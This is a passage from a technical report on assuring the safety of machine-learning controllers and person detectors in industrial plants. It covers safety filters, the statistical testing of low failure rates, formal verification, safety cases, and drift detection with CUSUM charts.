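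*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count this system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it may just combine prediction with optimisation. The distinction matters little for the system's safety, since trained networks' predictions determine the cooling either way.

The survey includes live trials in two commercial buildings, which researchers ran with the building management company Trane Technologies and published in 2022. The controller had two kinds of limit. Limits on its own commands, like a cap on the tank's inflow, held by construction. Limits on future sensor readings, like the level in the tank, depended on a prediction, so the researchers added a pessimistic margin. If no safe action remained, the existing controller took over.

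There is still little independent evidence. The 14–21% saving in the table comes from *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), which cites another team's work. The same paper reports that critics faulted Google's earlier claim of a 40% saving from AI recommendations in 2016 for lacking peer review and reproducibility. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in production-scale data centres as still at an early stage, and *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from deployments has lagged behind the development of algorithms.

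The hotel system, one of the newest, has run only in *shadow mode*, where the software logs the model's commands but does not carry them out. Ali and colleagues conclude that only a trial with real control can show whether the model does better than the existing controller. *LC-Opt* (2025) proposes a similar path for liquid cooling in data centres: building the guardrails, testing on real hardware, running in shadow mode, and then controlling a less critical part of the plant under supervision.

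Some of the hotel system's rules would be far too lax for a chemical plant, though they may be tolerable in a hotel, where a violation usually means a warm bedroom. A controller can qualify for active control after five hours in shadow mode with a predicted violation rate below 40%, and it loses control automatically only when the measured rate reaches 60%.

### Whether the limits are easier to justify

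Someone could object that the plant now relies on an unproven filter instead of an unproven learned controller. The tank's filter depends on the outflow, the accuracy of the level sensor and the speed of the valve. A filter for a distillation column would also depend on the feed, the weather and the condition of the condenser. If engineers estimated these values from the model's training records, the filter's limits could share the model's errors.

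The limits are still much easier to justify than the learned controller. A technician can time a valve in an afternoon, and a reviewer can check the tank's inequality line by line, but nobody can check a million parameters that way. Limits based on physics, such as the condenser's capacity, also don't depend on whether the records include a particular feed.

The more a plant relies on the limits, the more evidence they need. If the analyst claims no risk reduction for the limits, the trip has to be good enough without them, and an error in the limits mostly reduces production. For limits in the basic process control system, the analyst can claim at most the small risk reduction that IEC 61511 allows for that system. A plant that wants to claim more has to build the limits to the safety standard, which makes them practically another trip. Strong evidence for the limits can also help an operator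 argue for usage level D under TR 5469.

The limits must also stay where the engineers set them. Gamble and Gao wrote that Google had deliberately kept the AI to a narrow range, which reduced energy savings, and would widen the range as the technology matured. Many plant managers will want to widen theirs after a good first year. A year without trouble inside the old range is little evidence that the new one is safe, so each change should get the same review as a change to a trip setting.

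### Frequent interventions

An optimising controller that runs the plant close to its limits can make the trip act more often. Jäger and colleagues note that safety filters can introduce chattering (rapid back-and-forth corrections). In a process plant, this would wear out valves. Switching to a backup can also disturb the process. If a monitor switches 200 times a year and one switch in a hundred overshoots far enough to trigger the trip, the trip has to act twice a year. That rate takes the trip out of low-demand mode and changes how engineers set its SIL.

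This is a reason to design the limits well, not to remove them, since the same model would set off the trip more often without them. Engineers can leave a wide gap between the filter's limit and the trip's, choose a gain that makes the filter act early and gently, and make the handover smooth, as Google did. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) mentions another remedy, Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller passes some information to the complex one to reduce unnecessary switches.

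Some evidence also suggests that correcting a controller's commands works better than relying on training alone. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* describes a team that first trained a cooling controller to imitate existing control and then corrected its commands. This led to far fewer temperature violations than building the safety goal into the model's reward, and it still saved substantial power.

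Besides comparing the model with and without limits, the plant should compare the limited model with the conventional controller it replaced, which may have used more steam but rarely came near the trip. If interventions become routine, engineers should retrain or restrict the model even if the filter has caught every bad command so far.

### Processes without a simple safe state

Closing the inlet makes the tank safe, but stopping the feed may not make a reactor safe if its reaction gives off heat, because the material already inside can keep reacting. The reactor's backup controller has to keep cooling and stirring, perhaps for hours, so a fixed "off" position would be dangerous.

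Some learned controllers have no automatic backup. At Yokkaichi, conventional control had never managed the two valves well, which was the reason for trying AI. If operators there switch the model off, they have to adjust the valves by hand again.

For a lot of industrial equipment, a backup can be inefficient as long as it is safe. Simple rules can overcool a data centre, and operators can usually keep a distillation column stable by using more steam than necessary. Where a plant has no wasteful but safe way to run and events move too fast for people to respond, the learned controller should only advise, or move a setpoint within a range that the conventional loop can handle.

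### Why Example B has no simple checker

Conventional logic can limit the commands sent to a steam valve because a few measurements show whether a command is dangerous. The camera system in Example B outputs only "person" or "no person", and a wrong "no person" looks exactly like a correct one. To catch the mistake, a checker would have to detect whether somebody is there, which is the problem the network was trained to solve.

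*Synergistic Simplex* applies the architecture to perception, following the earlier Perception Simplex. Both depend on *functional redundancy*, the use of different algorithms or kinds of sensor so that the components share fewer failures than two copies of one network would.

In Example B, the second sensor could be a laser scanner that stops the arm when any object comes too close. The cameras would slow the arm while a person is still several metres away, so the scanner would rarely have to stop it. The scanner would then perform the safety function. If the network missed a kneeling worker, the scanner would stop the arm abruptly and prevent an injury.

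A scanner that the cameras cannot overrule is a good solution for many factories, but it also stops the arm for pallets and trolleys. Some factories may have bought a trained model so that the arm could keep moving when those pass. If the cameras can overrule the scanner when they identify an object as a pallet, the worker's safety depends on the model again, and the model's maker has to show how often it misses people.

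## Testing a learned component that performs the safety function

SIL 2 allows the network in Example B to miss about one person in 500,000 entries to the robot's area. Testing can confirm such a low rate, but only with a very large number of trials.

### How many trials without a miss

Suppose the network misses a person with probability *p* each time somebody enters, and each entry is independent of the others. The chance of *n* entries in a row without a miss is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss probability is below *p*, the maker needs a run so long that a network with exactly that probability would have at most one chance in twenty of completing it:

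(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

When *p* is small, the required number of demands is close to 3/*p*. The same rule limits what we can conclude from a trouble-free year of steam control. For functions with an hourly target, hours of operation replace demands. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives rounded versions of these figures.

| Claim | Failure-free experience for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
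|---|---|---|
| PFD below 0.1 | 29 demands | 44 demands |
| PFD below 0.01 | 299 demands | 459 demands |
| PFD below 0.001 | 2,995 demands | 4,603 demands |
| PFH below 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 hours (34 years) | 460,000 hours (53 years) |
| PFH below 10⁻⁶ | 3 million hours (340 years) | 4.6 million hours (530 years) |
| PFH below 10⁻⁷ | 30 million hours (3,400 years) | 46 million hours (5,300 years) |

The test for Example B needs about 1.5 million entries without a miss, which would take 300 years at one robot cell. This is a minimum, because the SIL 2 allowance also has to cover the camera hardware, the processor and the brakes. If the network gets half the allowance, the test needs three million entries.

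A test that allows no misses rejects many good networks. A network with half the permitted miss rate has only a 22% chance of getting through 1.5 million entries without a miss. To have a 90% chance of passing, a network would need a miss rate of about 1/28 of the limit.

A maker can plan a longer test that tolerates a few misses. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) sets the number of test cases by limiting the chances of both accepting a bad system and rejecting a good one. Suppose the maker wants at most a 5% chance of passing a network whose miss rate is at the limit, and at least a 90% chance of passing one with half that miss rate. The test then needs about 13 million entries and allows up to 17 misses.

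IEC 61508 does not require developers to demonstrate a software failure rate in this way. Ladkin and Littlewood think such demonstrations should be routine, but know of very few that developers have carried out and adequately shown to assessors. They wrote their note because they found the 2010 edition's annex on statistical evaluation sparse and sometimes misleading. According to IEC, the third edition revises that annex with new wording, explanations and examples.

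### What counts as a trial

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and come from real use, that the system stays the same throughout, and that somebody notices every failure.

A worker who spends 20 seconds in view of four cameras, each taking ten images a second, appears in 800 images. If the network misses her in one image, it will probably miss her in the next, so all 800 count as one trial. A test on 1.5 million such images would therefore contain fewer than 1,900 trials. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which concerns laser-based object detection for vehicles, applies the 3/p rule to "units". A unit can be a single frame or a whole recorded sequence, but the test has to treat it as one independent draw.

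Separate entries can also be related. If the same twenty people work near the robot all summer, 5,000 entries provide little evidence of how the network handles winter coats. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied a nuclear plant's protection system and found that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic". When failures cluster, software with a high failure probability can still be very likely to complete a long test without failing.

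Ladkin and Littlewood require future inputs to have exactly the same distribution as those in the test, not just a similar one. One of their examples is software with a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The operating records look excellent because they never contain that combination, but the software will fail repeatedly for a new customer whose equipment occasionally produces it. In another example, a developer assured assessors that its software did not depend on GPS, but the software soon stopped working properly after the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

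No two factories are identical, so the maker of Example B can at best test a representative mix of them. An average over many factories can hide a bad one. If Example B misses no entries in 299 factories and one in every 1,667 in another, the average miss rate is still one in 500,000. Example B would miss a worker in that last factory about three times a year.

When the component fails to detect a person, the miss is easy to overlook because most misses cause no accident. The robot arm may be at the far end of its reach when the worker walks past, so nobody reports anything. The maker needs a separate record, such as a laser scanner that logs every entry or reviewers who watch the video. If the reviewers overlook half the misses, the maker needs twice as many entries to support the same claim about the miss rate.

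### One missed person, or one retraining

Suppose the network misses a kneeling worker after 900,000 entries. If the maker had planned from the start to allow one miss, it would need about 2.4 million entries in total instead of 1.5 million. It can't plan for no misses and then switch to the longer test when one occurs, because that would raise the chance of passing a network at the limit from 5% to 7.6%.

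Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate the effect of failures differently. They work out how many demands, including failed ones, an assessor needs to see before assigning a 99% probability that software will handle its next 46 demands correctly. The number depends on what the assessor believed beforehand about the software's probability of failure. The middle column gives the number for an assessor who considered every failure probability equally likely. The right-hand column specifies only a few features of the assessor's prior belief and gives the number for the worst case consistent with them.

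| Failures seen | Demands needed, all probabilities equally likely | Demands needed, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 |

Developers will usually want to fix the fault and restart the count from zero. Salako and Muhammad cite 1997 work by Littlewood and Wright showing that this is less cautious than keeping the failure in the count and assuming that the fix changed nothing, even though restarting discards all the earlier successes. In the middle column, restarting requires 4,602 further demands, while keeping the failure in the count requires at least 4,627, and considerably more if the failure came early.

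Retraining can make a network miss people it used to detect, which is a further reason not to trust the fix.

Retraining also breaks the assumption of an unchanged system, even if no miss has occurred. Strictly, the new version starts with no evidence. The maker can recover much of the evidence by running the new version on saved recordings from the test, which isn't possible if the test consisted only of live operation. This works only if the developers haven't used those recordings for training or for choosing between versions. If they try 20 versions that are all at the limit, and the versions' misses are unrelated, at least one has a 64% chance of passing by luck.

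### The argument from 1993

Two articles from 1993 still shape the debate about testing critical software. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, was written for NASA and covers "ultrareliable" systems, which must fail less than once in ten million hours. In one example, the system is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, waiting for a single failure would take more than a million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

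They also tested whether software improves predictably as programmers repair it. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to less than 0.001 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to become ultrareliable, and the last fault would take about 340,000 years to appear. Each repair makes the next fault rarer and therefore harder to find. A maker that repeatedly retrains its network on the people the network failed to detect will have the same problem.

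In their article on validating "ultrahigh dependability", Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, including a system's structure and the quality of its engineering. They concluded that combining these sources helps but is not enough to validate such extreme levels. They also gave a simple rule that software which has run for some time without failure has about an even chance of running that long again without failure, if an assessor knows nothing else about it. Ten years without missing a person would therefore give about an even chance of missing no one in the next ten, whereas SIL 2 requires a chance of at least 90%.

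These arguments apply fully at SIL 3 and above. In high-demand mode, SIL 2 covers failure rates between one per million hours and one per ten million hours, a range Butler and Finelli call moderate reliability. They also accept that testing can work for a system if it rarely receives inputs and testers can run it much faster than real time.

Example B partly fits that exception. Replaying 1.5 million ten-second recordings would take one computer about six months, or a hundred computers less than two days. Deciding whether each answer was right is the slow part, as Butler and Finelli warn. At 30 seconds per recording, reviewers would need about 12,500 hours, or seven working years. The maker would also have to collect the recordings, perhaps from 300 robot cells over a year. A large company could afford this if its product had a big enough market, but a small one probably could not. A SIL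 3 claim would need ten times as much testing.

### What earlier evidence can add

Bayesian methods let an assessor use evidence from before the test. The assessor starts with a prior, which is a belief about the miss probability, and updates it with the test results. Few assessors can justify a complete prior, so *conservative Bayesian inference* requires only part of one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a paper on autonomous vehicles, gives the example of an assessor who is 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. Many complete priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the worst result.

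The saving can be large. Suppose an assessor is already 90% confident that the network in Example B misses at most one person in five million, ten times better than necessary. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, give a formula that, for a test without failures, reduces to:

confidence = 0.9 · G / (0.9 · G + 0.1 · B)

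*G* is the chance that a network with one miss in five million completes the test without a miss, and *B* is the same chance for a network just over the permitted one in 500,000. For a test of 415,000 entries, *G* is 0.92 and *B* is 0.44, so if the network has no misses, the assessor can be 95% confident that it meets the limit. The ordinary calculation requires 1.5 million entries, and this test uses little more than a quarter of that.

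The 90% figure is the weak point. Salako and Muhammad suggest basing it on independent tests, robustness analyses, the quality of the development work and experience with comparable systems. Assessors have little such experience with person detectors, and some of it is discouraging. Salako and Muhammad cite an older comparison of 16 pedestrian detectors in which errors persisted across six data sets. Good development procedures can support a claim of systematic capability for the software, but they don't justify believing that it misses only one in five million.

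When a claim relies on a prior, a single failure can also reduce the assessor's confidence to zero, as in one of Salako and Muhammad's scenarios, where no number of later successes restores it. A sceptic could argue that a good enough classifier would almost never fail in that way, so the failure must mean this one is not good enough. The assessor can answer this only with evidence that even good classifiers have some minimum rate of each type of failure.

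Salako and Muhammad mainly warn that records that count failures without giving their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. The maker of Example B should therefore record false stops and missed people separately from the first day of testing.

### Proving properties of a network

Formal verification can prove, as testing cannot, that a network behaves correctly for every input in a given range. A verification tool takes a range for each input and calculates, layer by layer, the range of values the network could produce. If that output range lies inside the safe range, the proof is complete. If not, the calculation may have been too coarse, so the tool divides the inputs into smaller ranges and repeats it. The tool may instead find a counterexample, which is an input that produces an unsafe output.

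The researchers who build these tools hold an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes 25 sets of problems, with networks ranging from about 100 parameters to the 138 million of VGGNet-16, an image classifier. Tools often run out of time on hard problems, so a network's inclusion does not mean it was verified. The organisers give 10 points for a right answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one, and they include a set of problems that tests the verifiers. A manufacturer that relied on such a tool would have to qualify it like any other support tool under IEC 61508.

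The property usually checked for image networks is that a small change in brightness does not change the answer. One set of test problems allows each colour value in a picture to change by 1/255, a single step on the standard brightness scale. The networks in this set are deliberately small versions of a modern design and classify only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly. A tool can therefore prove that a network's answer stays the same under small changes to one picture, even if the network is often wrong about other pictures.

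In Example B, such a proof would show that slight camera noise cannot make the network miss a worker it detected in a test image. It would not cover the same worker one step to the left, because that changes many pixels by far more than 1/255. No one can specify all the images that contain a kneeling person, so there is no complete property to prove.

Verification is much more useful for the soft sensor that estimates a reactor's hottest temperature. The sensor has perhaps a dozen inputs with known ranges, and engineers can write rules for it, such as that the estimate must never be lower than the highest wall reading and must never fall when a wall reading rises. Collins Aerospace entered a similar problem in the competition, with rules of both kinds for networks of 60,000 to 262,000 parameters that estimate how much life an aircraft component has left. Proving that the soft sensor obeys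 its rules would rule out some of the worst errors, but its estimate could still be 40 °C too low, so engineers would still have to compare it with measured temperatures.

Researchers can also verify a neural controller together with the equipment it controls. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools applied to 12 such problems. In one, a network with five layers of 20 neurons keeps a car at a safe distance from the car in front. The tools have to show that, for a narrow range of starting speeds and positions, the distance stays safe for five seconds after the leading car brakes. This problem is closer to Example A than to Example B. Sasaki and colleagues write that current methods still cannot verify very large networks in many real applications.

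### Covering the operating conditions

Testers also need to know which situations they have tried. The maker can start by defining an *operational design domain*, a written description of the conditions in which the system is meant to work. For Example B, the description might list six postures, five light levels, five types of clothing, four degrees of concealment and four distances, which makes 2,400 combinations.

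Checking each combination is a good way to find gaps. If nobody has tested the component on a worker kneeling in poor light behind a pallet, the table will have an empty cell. But coverage is a weak basis for estimating a failure rate. Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1% in every combination would need 299 independent entries in each, or about 718,000 in all, and 1% is still 5,000 times the permitted rate.

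To estimate the overall rate, the maker has to know how often each combination occurs in real factories. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* proposes describing the domain with probabilities and drawing test cases from that description. Its methods also handle existing test cases that don't match the real frequencies, which is common when testers have concentrated on difficult scenes. The result depends on the assumed frequencies. If the maker assumes that workers kneel in one entry in a thousand, but in some factories they kneel in one in ten, the calculated miss rate could be far too low.

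The list may also be incomplete, and a table with 2,400 full cells gives no warning of a posture that nobody thought to include.

### Unfamiliar inputs and second channels

A monitor for unfamiliar inputs is meant to handle situations that the list leaves out. One common method compares a network's internal values for a new image with those for its training images. If they differ too much, the system stops the arm, whatever the network's answer was. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of the technical report TR 5469 lists detection mechanisms for switching as one of its control measures.

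The threshold is difficult to set. Four cameras that take ten images a second produce about 3.5 million images a day. A monitor that wrongly flagged one image in 10,000 could stop the arm almost 350 times a day, and the factory would soon switch it off. The maker could require several flagged images in a row before the arm stops, but the arm would then keep moving for longer when the alarm was real. Any such monitor will also fail to catch some misses, because a network can miss a person in a scene that looks ordinary.

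Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, has developed a different kind of monitor for person detection. It looks for individual body parts as well as the whole person, so it may recognise a worker from an arm or a head when a pallet hides the rest. This should help with the kneeling worker. But if the monitor uses the same cameras as the main detector, a dirty lens or a dark corner could cause both to fail.

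A monitor or second detector reduces the number of accidents, but it is hard to demonstrate a large reduction. Suppose the network misses one person in 50,000, and a monitor catches 90% of those misses. Together they would meet the limit of one in 500,000. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least 90%, the maker must test it on 29 of the network's misses, and it must catch every one. Collecting 29 misses at that rate takes about 1.45 million entries, almost as many as testing the complete system directly.

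The maker could avoid this by assuming that the two detectors fail independently. If each misses one person in a thousand, both would then miss the same person only once in a million entries. But if the second detector also misses 5% of the people the first one misses, both will miss the same person once in 20,000 entries, which is 50 times as often.

Butler and Finelli discuss the best-known experiment on this question, in which Knight and Leveson had people write 27 versions of the same program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Later experiments confirmed the result, although researchers disagreed about how far to trust such experiments. Some inputs were evidently difficult for several of the programs even though different people wrote them, and two networks trained on the same pictures have even more in common.

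Different sensors are a better basis for independence than different networks. A thermal camera does not need daylight, and a radar does not depend on the colour of somebody's clothes. They may still share weaknesses, such as failing to detect a worker completely hidden behind a steel cabinet. The maker can look for shared causes of failure and test each one, which gives assessors something concrete to examine. But according to Butler and Finelli, separate tests of each channel can't prove that joint failures are very rare, because the rate of joint failures has to be about as low as the target for the whole system.

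### Putting the evidence into a safety case

No single method covers Example B, so the maker has to combine several in a safety case. AMLAS, from the University of York, is one of the most detailed guides to building a safety case for machine learning. It has six stages: assurance scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, developers produce specified evidence and fit it into a standard pattern of argument.

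For Example B, the main claim might be that the network misses fewer than one person in 500,000 entries in factories that meet stated conditions. The data stage would have to include a justification for the choice of training pictures, and the verification stage would include the 1.5 million test entries. The deployment stage would cover details such as camera height, as well as monitoring after installation.

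Other guides divide the work differently. The IET uses ten "pillars", including data, testing, security, human factors, maintenance and legal questions, and stresses that they affect each other. Fraunhofer IKS describes developing a person detector for industry using the lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800, a document on AI safety for road vehicles. It expects machine learning to meet the same safety standards as conventional software.

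A safety case makes doubts visible without removing them. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in the statistics and 90% confident that the test factories represent the customers' factories. The two doubts can add up to 15%, so confidence in the main claim may be as low as 85%. Testing another million entries in the same factories would barely help, but adding twenty different factories might.

A long document can make thin evidence look stronger than it is. A hundred pages on data management cannot replace the missing test entries. An assessor should therefore start with the number in the main claim and trace it back to the trials that support it.

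### What a certificate for person detection covers

Companies already sell learned person detection for industrial vehicles, but often as driver assistance, which is a much weaker claim than SIL 2. SICK's *Innovation on the move*, for example, calls its Vision AI product for wheel loaders and forklifts an "intelligent assistance system". For robot cells, Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* describes a prototype very close to Example B. The prototype uses cameras and AI to detect people and distinguish them from other objects, and is meant to outperform light barriers.

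An official test does exist for person detection systems on mobile machines such as excavators. DGUV Test, the testing body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, has applied its *Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (2026) since 1 February 2026. The principles cover visual systems that distinguish people from objects by shape and warn the driver. A system must pass the test to be eligible for the construction insurer's work safety awards.

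The test is practical and fairly demanding. The main conditions are:

- A test person stands or kneels in at least 20 positions, with and without a high-visibility vest and helmet.
- In at least ten more positions, an object hides about a third of the person.
- The system must detect the person and give a warning every time, and its detection time must not exceed 300 milliseconds.
- It must never mistake a cylinder the size of a small barrel for a person, even when the cylinder is wearing a high-visibility vest.

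This comes to roughly 100 to 200 trials, depending on how the testers combine positions and postures. Even if 200 trials were a random sample of real use, a perfect result would only rule out miss rates above about 1.5%, and Example B needs a rate 7,500 times lower. The trials are also far from random, because the machine stands still, the test person is between 1.50 and 1.90 metres tall, there is no heavy rain, dust, fog or smoke, and the required postures do not include lying down.

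This does not count against the test as a check on a driver's aid, because the driver still has to look around. DGUV Test also usefully requires the system to identify its software version, document its operating limits and make it obvious to the driver when detection has stopped working, none of which a failure rate would cover. But the principles set no SIL for the detection function and no *performance level*, the similar scale that many machine builders use. They do require compliance with a separate set of general principles for assistance systems.

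A factory that wants to use a learned detector as its only protection should ask the vendor for a copy of the safety certificate. The certificate should name the standard, the safety level and the exact software version, and state whether the assessment covered the network's ability to detect people or only the electronics. If it covered detection, the factory should ask how many independent entries by people into the protected area the maker tested, and whether the test conditions matched the factory's.

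The factory should also ask how updates are tested. When a maker changes part of a product that has already passed, DGUV Test can examine just the differences from the original. That works well for a new mounting bracket or display, but retraining may change every parameter in the network, so testing the differences fairly could mean repeating all the detection trials.

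## Detecting drift while the controller runs

A learned controller can pass every test before installation and later become unsafe through drift, so engineers have to look for drift while it is running.

### Where drift comes from

*Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), a review of models that run alongside physical equipment, lists ageing equipment, varying materials, degrading sensors and new operating conditions among the causes. Drift may be sudden or gradual, and it may recur, as when cooling water warms up every summer. The remedy depends on the cause:

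| Source | Example | Usual pace | Where to look | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fouling or catalyst ageing | Deposits build up in the condenser | Weeks to months | Valve positions | Clean the tubes or replace the catalyst |
| Sensor bias | A thermometer starts to read 2 °C low | Days to years | A second instrument | Recalibrate the sensor |
| New feedstock | A supplier delivers a heavier mixture | Hours | Feed analysis | Restrict the controller until engineers have tested it on the new feed |
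| Continuing learning | Nightly retraining weakens the response to high pressure | Overnight | Replayed recordings | Restore an earlier version |

Retraining is the wrong response to drift caused by a faulty sensor. If engineers retrain the controller on data from a thermometer that reads 2 °C low, the new model will treat the low readings as normal.

Drift caused by the model's continued learning is the easiest kind to isolate. Engineers can run an earlier version of the model and the current one on the same recorded situations and compare their commands. Because the inputs are identical, any difference comes from the model.

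### Why a closed loop hides drift

The tank described at the beginning has to stay at 80 °C. If its thermometer reads 2 °C low, the controller adds steam until the reading returns to 80 °C. The display then shows the target temperature even though the liquid is at 82 °C.

Fouling is hidden in a similar way. As the condenser in Example A gets dirty, the controller opens the cooling water valve further to hold the pressure. The valve might be 55% open in March and 90% open in September, while the pressure reading stays the same. In October the valve reaches 100%, and the pressure starts to climb. Plotting the valve position as well as the pressure would have given an engineer six months' warning.

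The controller also determines which data the plant collects. If it learns to avoid high feed rates, the plant will have few records of them, and nobody will notice if the model becomes wrong there. This matters for models fitted to data because, as *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers* (2026) points out, they are generally accurate only near the conditions the data came from. Engineers can get some of the missing information by making small planned changes, such as 2% more steam for an hour, and checking whether the column responds as the model predicts.

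Biased, noisy or late measurements can also make a feedback loop unstable. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) proposes watching for critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances as it approaches instability. Engineers can measure this without a model of the plant. However, it only warns of approaching instability, so it can miss a loop that holds a steady but wrong temperature.

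### Drift and proof tests

Technicians run periodic proof tests to find hidden breakages. For instance, they simulate a high pressure reading, check whether the shut-off valve closes, and repair it if it doesn't. A frozen model with nothing broken in it will always pass this kind of test, because it gives the same output for the same simulated input as it did on the day of installation.

The usual formula for a single valve's average probability of failure on demand, PFDavg ≈ λτ/2, assumes a constant failure rate λ and a test every τ hours that finds the failure. Drift violates both assumptions. Suppose a soft sensor estimates the highest temperature in a reactor for a safety trip, and deposits on the wall lower the estimate by 1 °C a month. The trip still acts in time if the error is no more than 6 °C. Once a year, technicians compare the estimate with a temporary probe's reading and correct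 it.

The trip then works for six months and fails on every demand for the next six, so its average probability of failure on demand is 0.5. Checking twice as often reduces that figure to zero, because the technicians now correct the error just as it reaches the limit, but the formula predicts only a halving. No value of λ describes this, since failure is impossible in month two and certain in month eight. A year of dirtier feed could shorten the safe period from six months to three, and the technicians would have no reason to change their schedule.

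Drift also undermines redundancy. If three soft sensors fail independently, each 1% of the time, at least two will be wrong together only about 0.03% of the time. If all three run the same model on the same fouled reactor, they go wrong together, and the figure rises to 1%. Soft sensors can also fail together across a market when every customer of one vendor switches to a new feedstock in the same season.

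A plant can still use its proof tests to detect drift if it adds a comparison with the real process, such as a reading from the temporary probe. It has to base the test interval on how fast the error could grow, which λ does not measure. Between tests, it needs continuous monitoring.

### A CUSUM chart on prediction error

One of the oldest drift detectors is the *CUSUM chart*, short for cumulative sum. It adds up errors over time so that small, persistent ones become detectable. To use one in Example A, the plant needs a prediction to compare with measurements, but many learned controllers output only a command. Suppose engineers therefore run a separate model that calculates the column's pressure every hour from the steam flow, the feed rate and the cooling water. While the column is known to be working properly, the error (measured minus predicted pressure) averages zero, with a standard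 deviation of 20 millibars.

Comparing the measured pressure with a model's prediction reveals drift that the controller's corrections would otherwise hide. When the condenser fouls, the controller uses more cooling water to hold the pressure. The model predicts a lower pressure for that much cooling, so the error (measured minus predicted pressure) becomes positive even though the pressure itself looks normal.

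The chart first divides each error by its normal standard deviation to get *y*, then updates two sums, one for errors that are too high and one for errors that are too low:

upper sum = max(0, previous upper sum + y − k)

lower sum = max(0, previous lower sum − y − k)

The chart raises an alarm when either sum exceeds *h*. The allowance *k* makes the sums fall back towards zero when nothing is wrong. Engineers usually set *k* to half the shift they want to find quickly, so *k* = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. They often set *h* to 5.

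Suppose fouling raises the average error by about 20 millibars, or one standard deviation, and both sums start at zero:

| Hour | Error (mbar) | y | Upper sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 24 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 4 | −4 | −0.2 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 36 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 20 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| 7 | 14 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 32 | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| 9 | 24 | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 18 | 0.9 | 5.3 |

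The alarm comes in hour 10. No single error reached two standard deviations, so a simple limit at three would not have triggered an alarm. The chart also shows roughly when the change began and how large it is. The upper sum has been above zero for ten hours, and the average error over those hours is 20.6 millibars.

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the average number of samples before an alarm for these settings. With no shift, a false alarm comes about every 465 samples. The chart finds a shift of half a standard deviation in 38 samples on average, a shift of one in about 10, and a shift of two in 4. A simple limit at three standard deviations needs about 44 samples to find a shift of one. How long all this takes depends on how often the plant takes a sample:

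| Sampling | Time between false alarms | Time to find a shift of 0.5 | Time to find a shift of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every minute | 7.8 hours | 38 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Every 15 minutes | 4.8 days | 9.5 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Every hour | 19 days | 38 hours | 10 hours |
| Every 8 hours | 5 months | 13 days | 3.5 days |

Hourly sampling looks about right for fouling, which develops over weeks. But at that rate one chart gives about 19 false alarms a year, and a plant with 20 such charts would get one almost every day. Engineers can raise *h* to reduce false alarms, but then every real shift takes longer to detect.

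Real fouling also grows gradually, whereas the figures assume a sudden step. If the average error rises by 0.05 standard deviations a day, it takes ten days to reach 0.5, and the upper sum tends to climb only after that. According to the review of digital twins, all detectors based on prediction error have a related weakness, because the error may grow only after conditions have changed. For a new feedstock, a direct analysis of the feed would usually give an earlier warning.

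### Samples that resemble each other

The figure of 465 depends on each error being independent of the one before. *Model based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (2019) notes that the usual calculations rely on this assumption, which is usually false in a process plant. A column responds slowly, so if the pressure is a little above the prediction now, it will probably still be above it a few minutes later. Statisticians call this autocorrelation.

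Correlated errors make the chart give many more false alarms. Ten errors in a row that average just over one standard deviation above normal set off an alarm. If the errors are independent, any given run of ten has about a 1 in 1,300 chance of doing this. If all ten move together completely, for instance because of one warm afternoon, the chance is about 1 in 6. Real plants fall somewhere between these two cases. *Investigating the performance of the Phase II Hotelling T2 chart* (2025) found that false alarms also became more frequent as correlation increased in a different chart, which was designed to give one every 370 samples.

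One remedy is to set *h* from the plant's own records. *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations* (2021) does this for sunspot counts, which are also autocorrelated. It resamples the normal records in blocks of consecutive values to preserve the correlation within each block, then adjusts *h* until false alarms are as rare as the user wants. An engineer could do the same with records from a few months of good operation.

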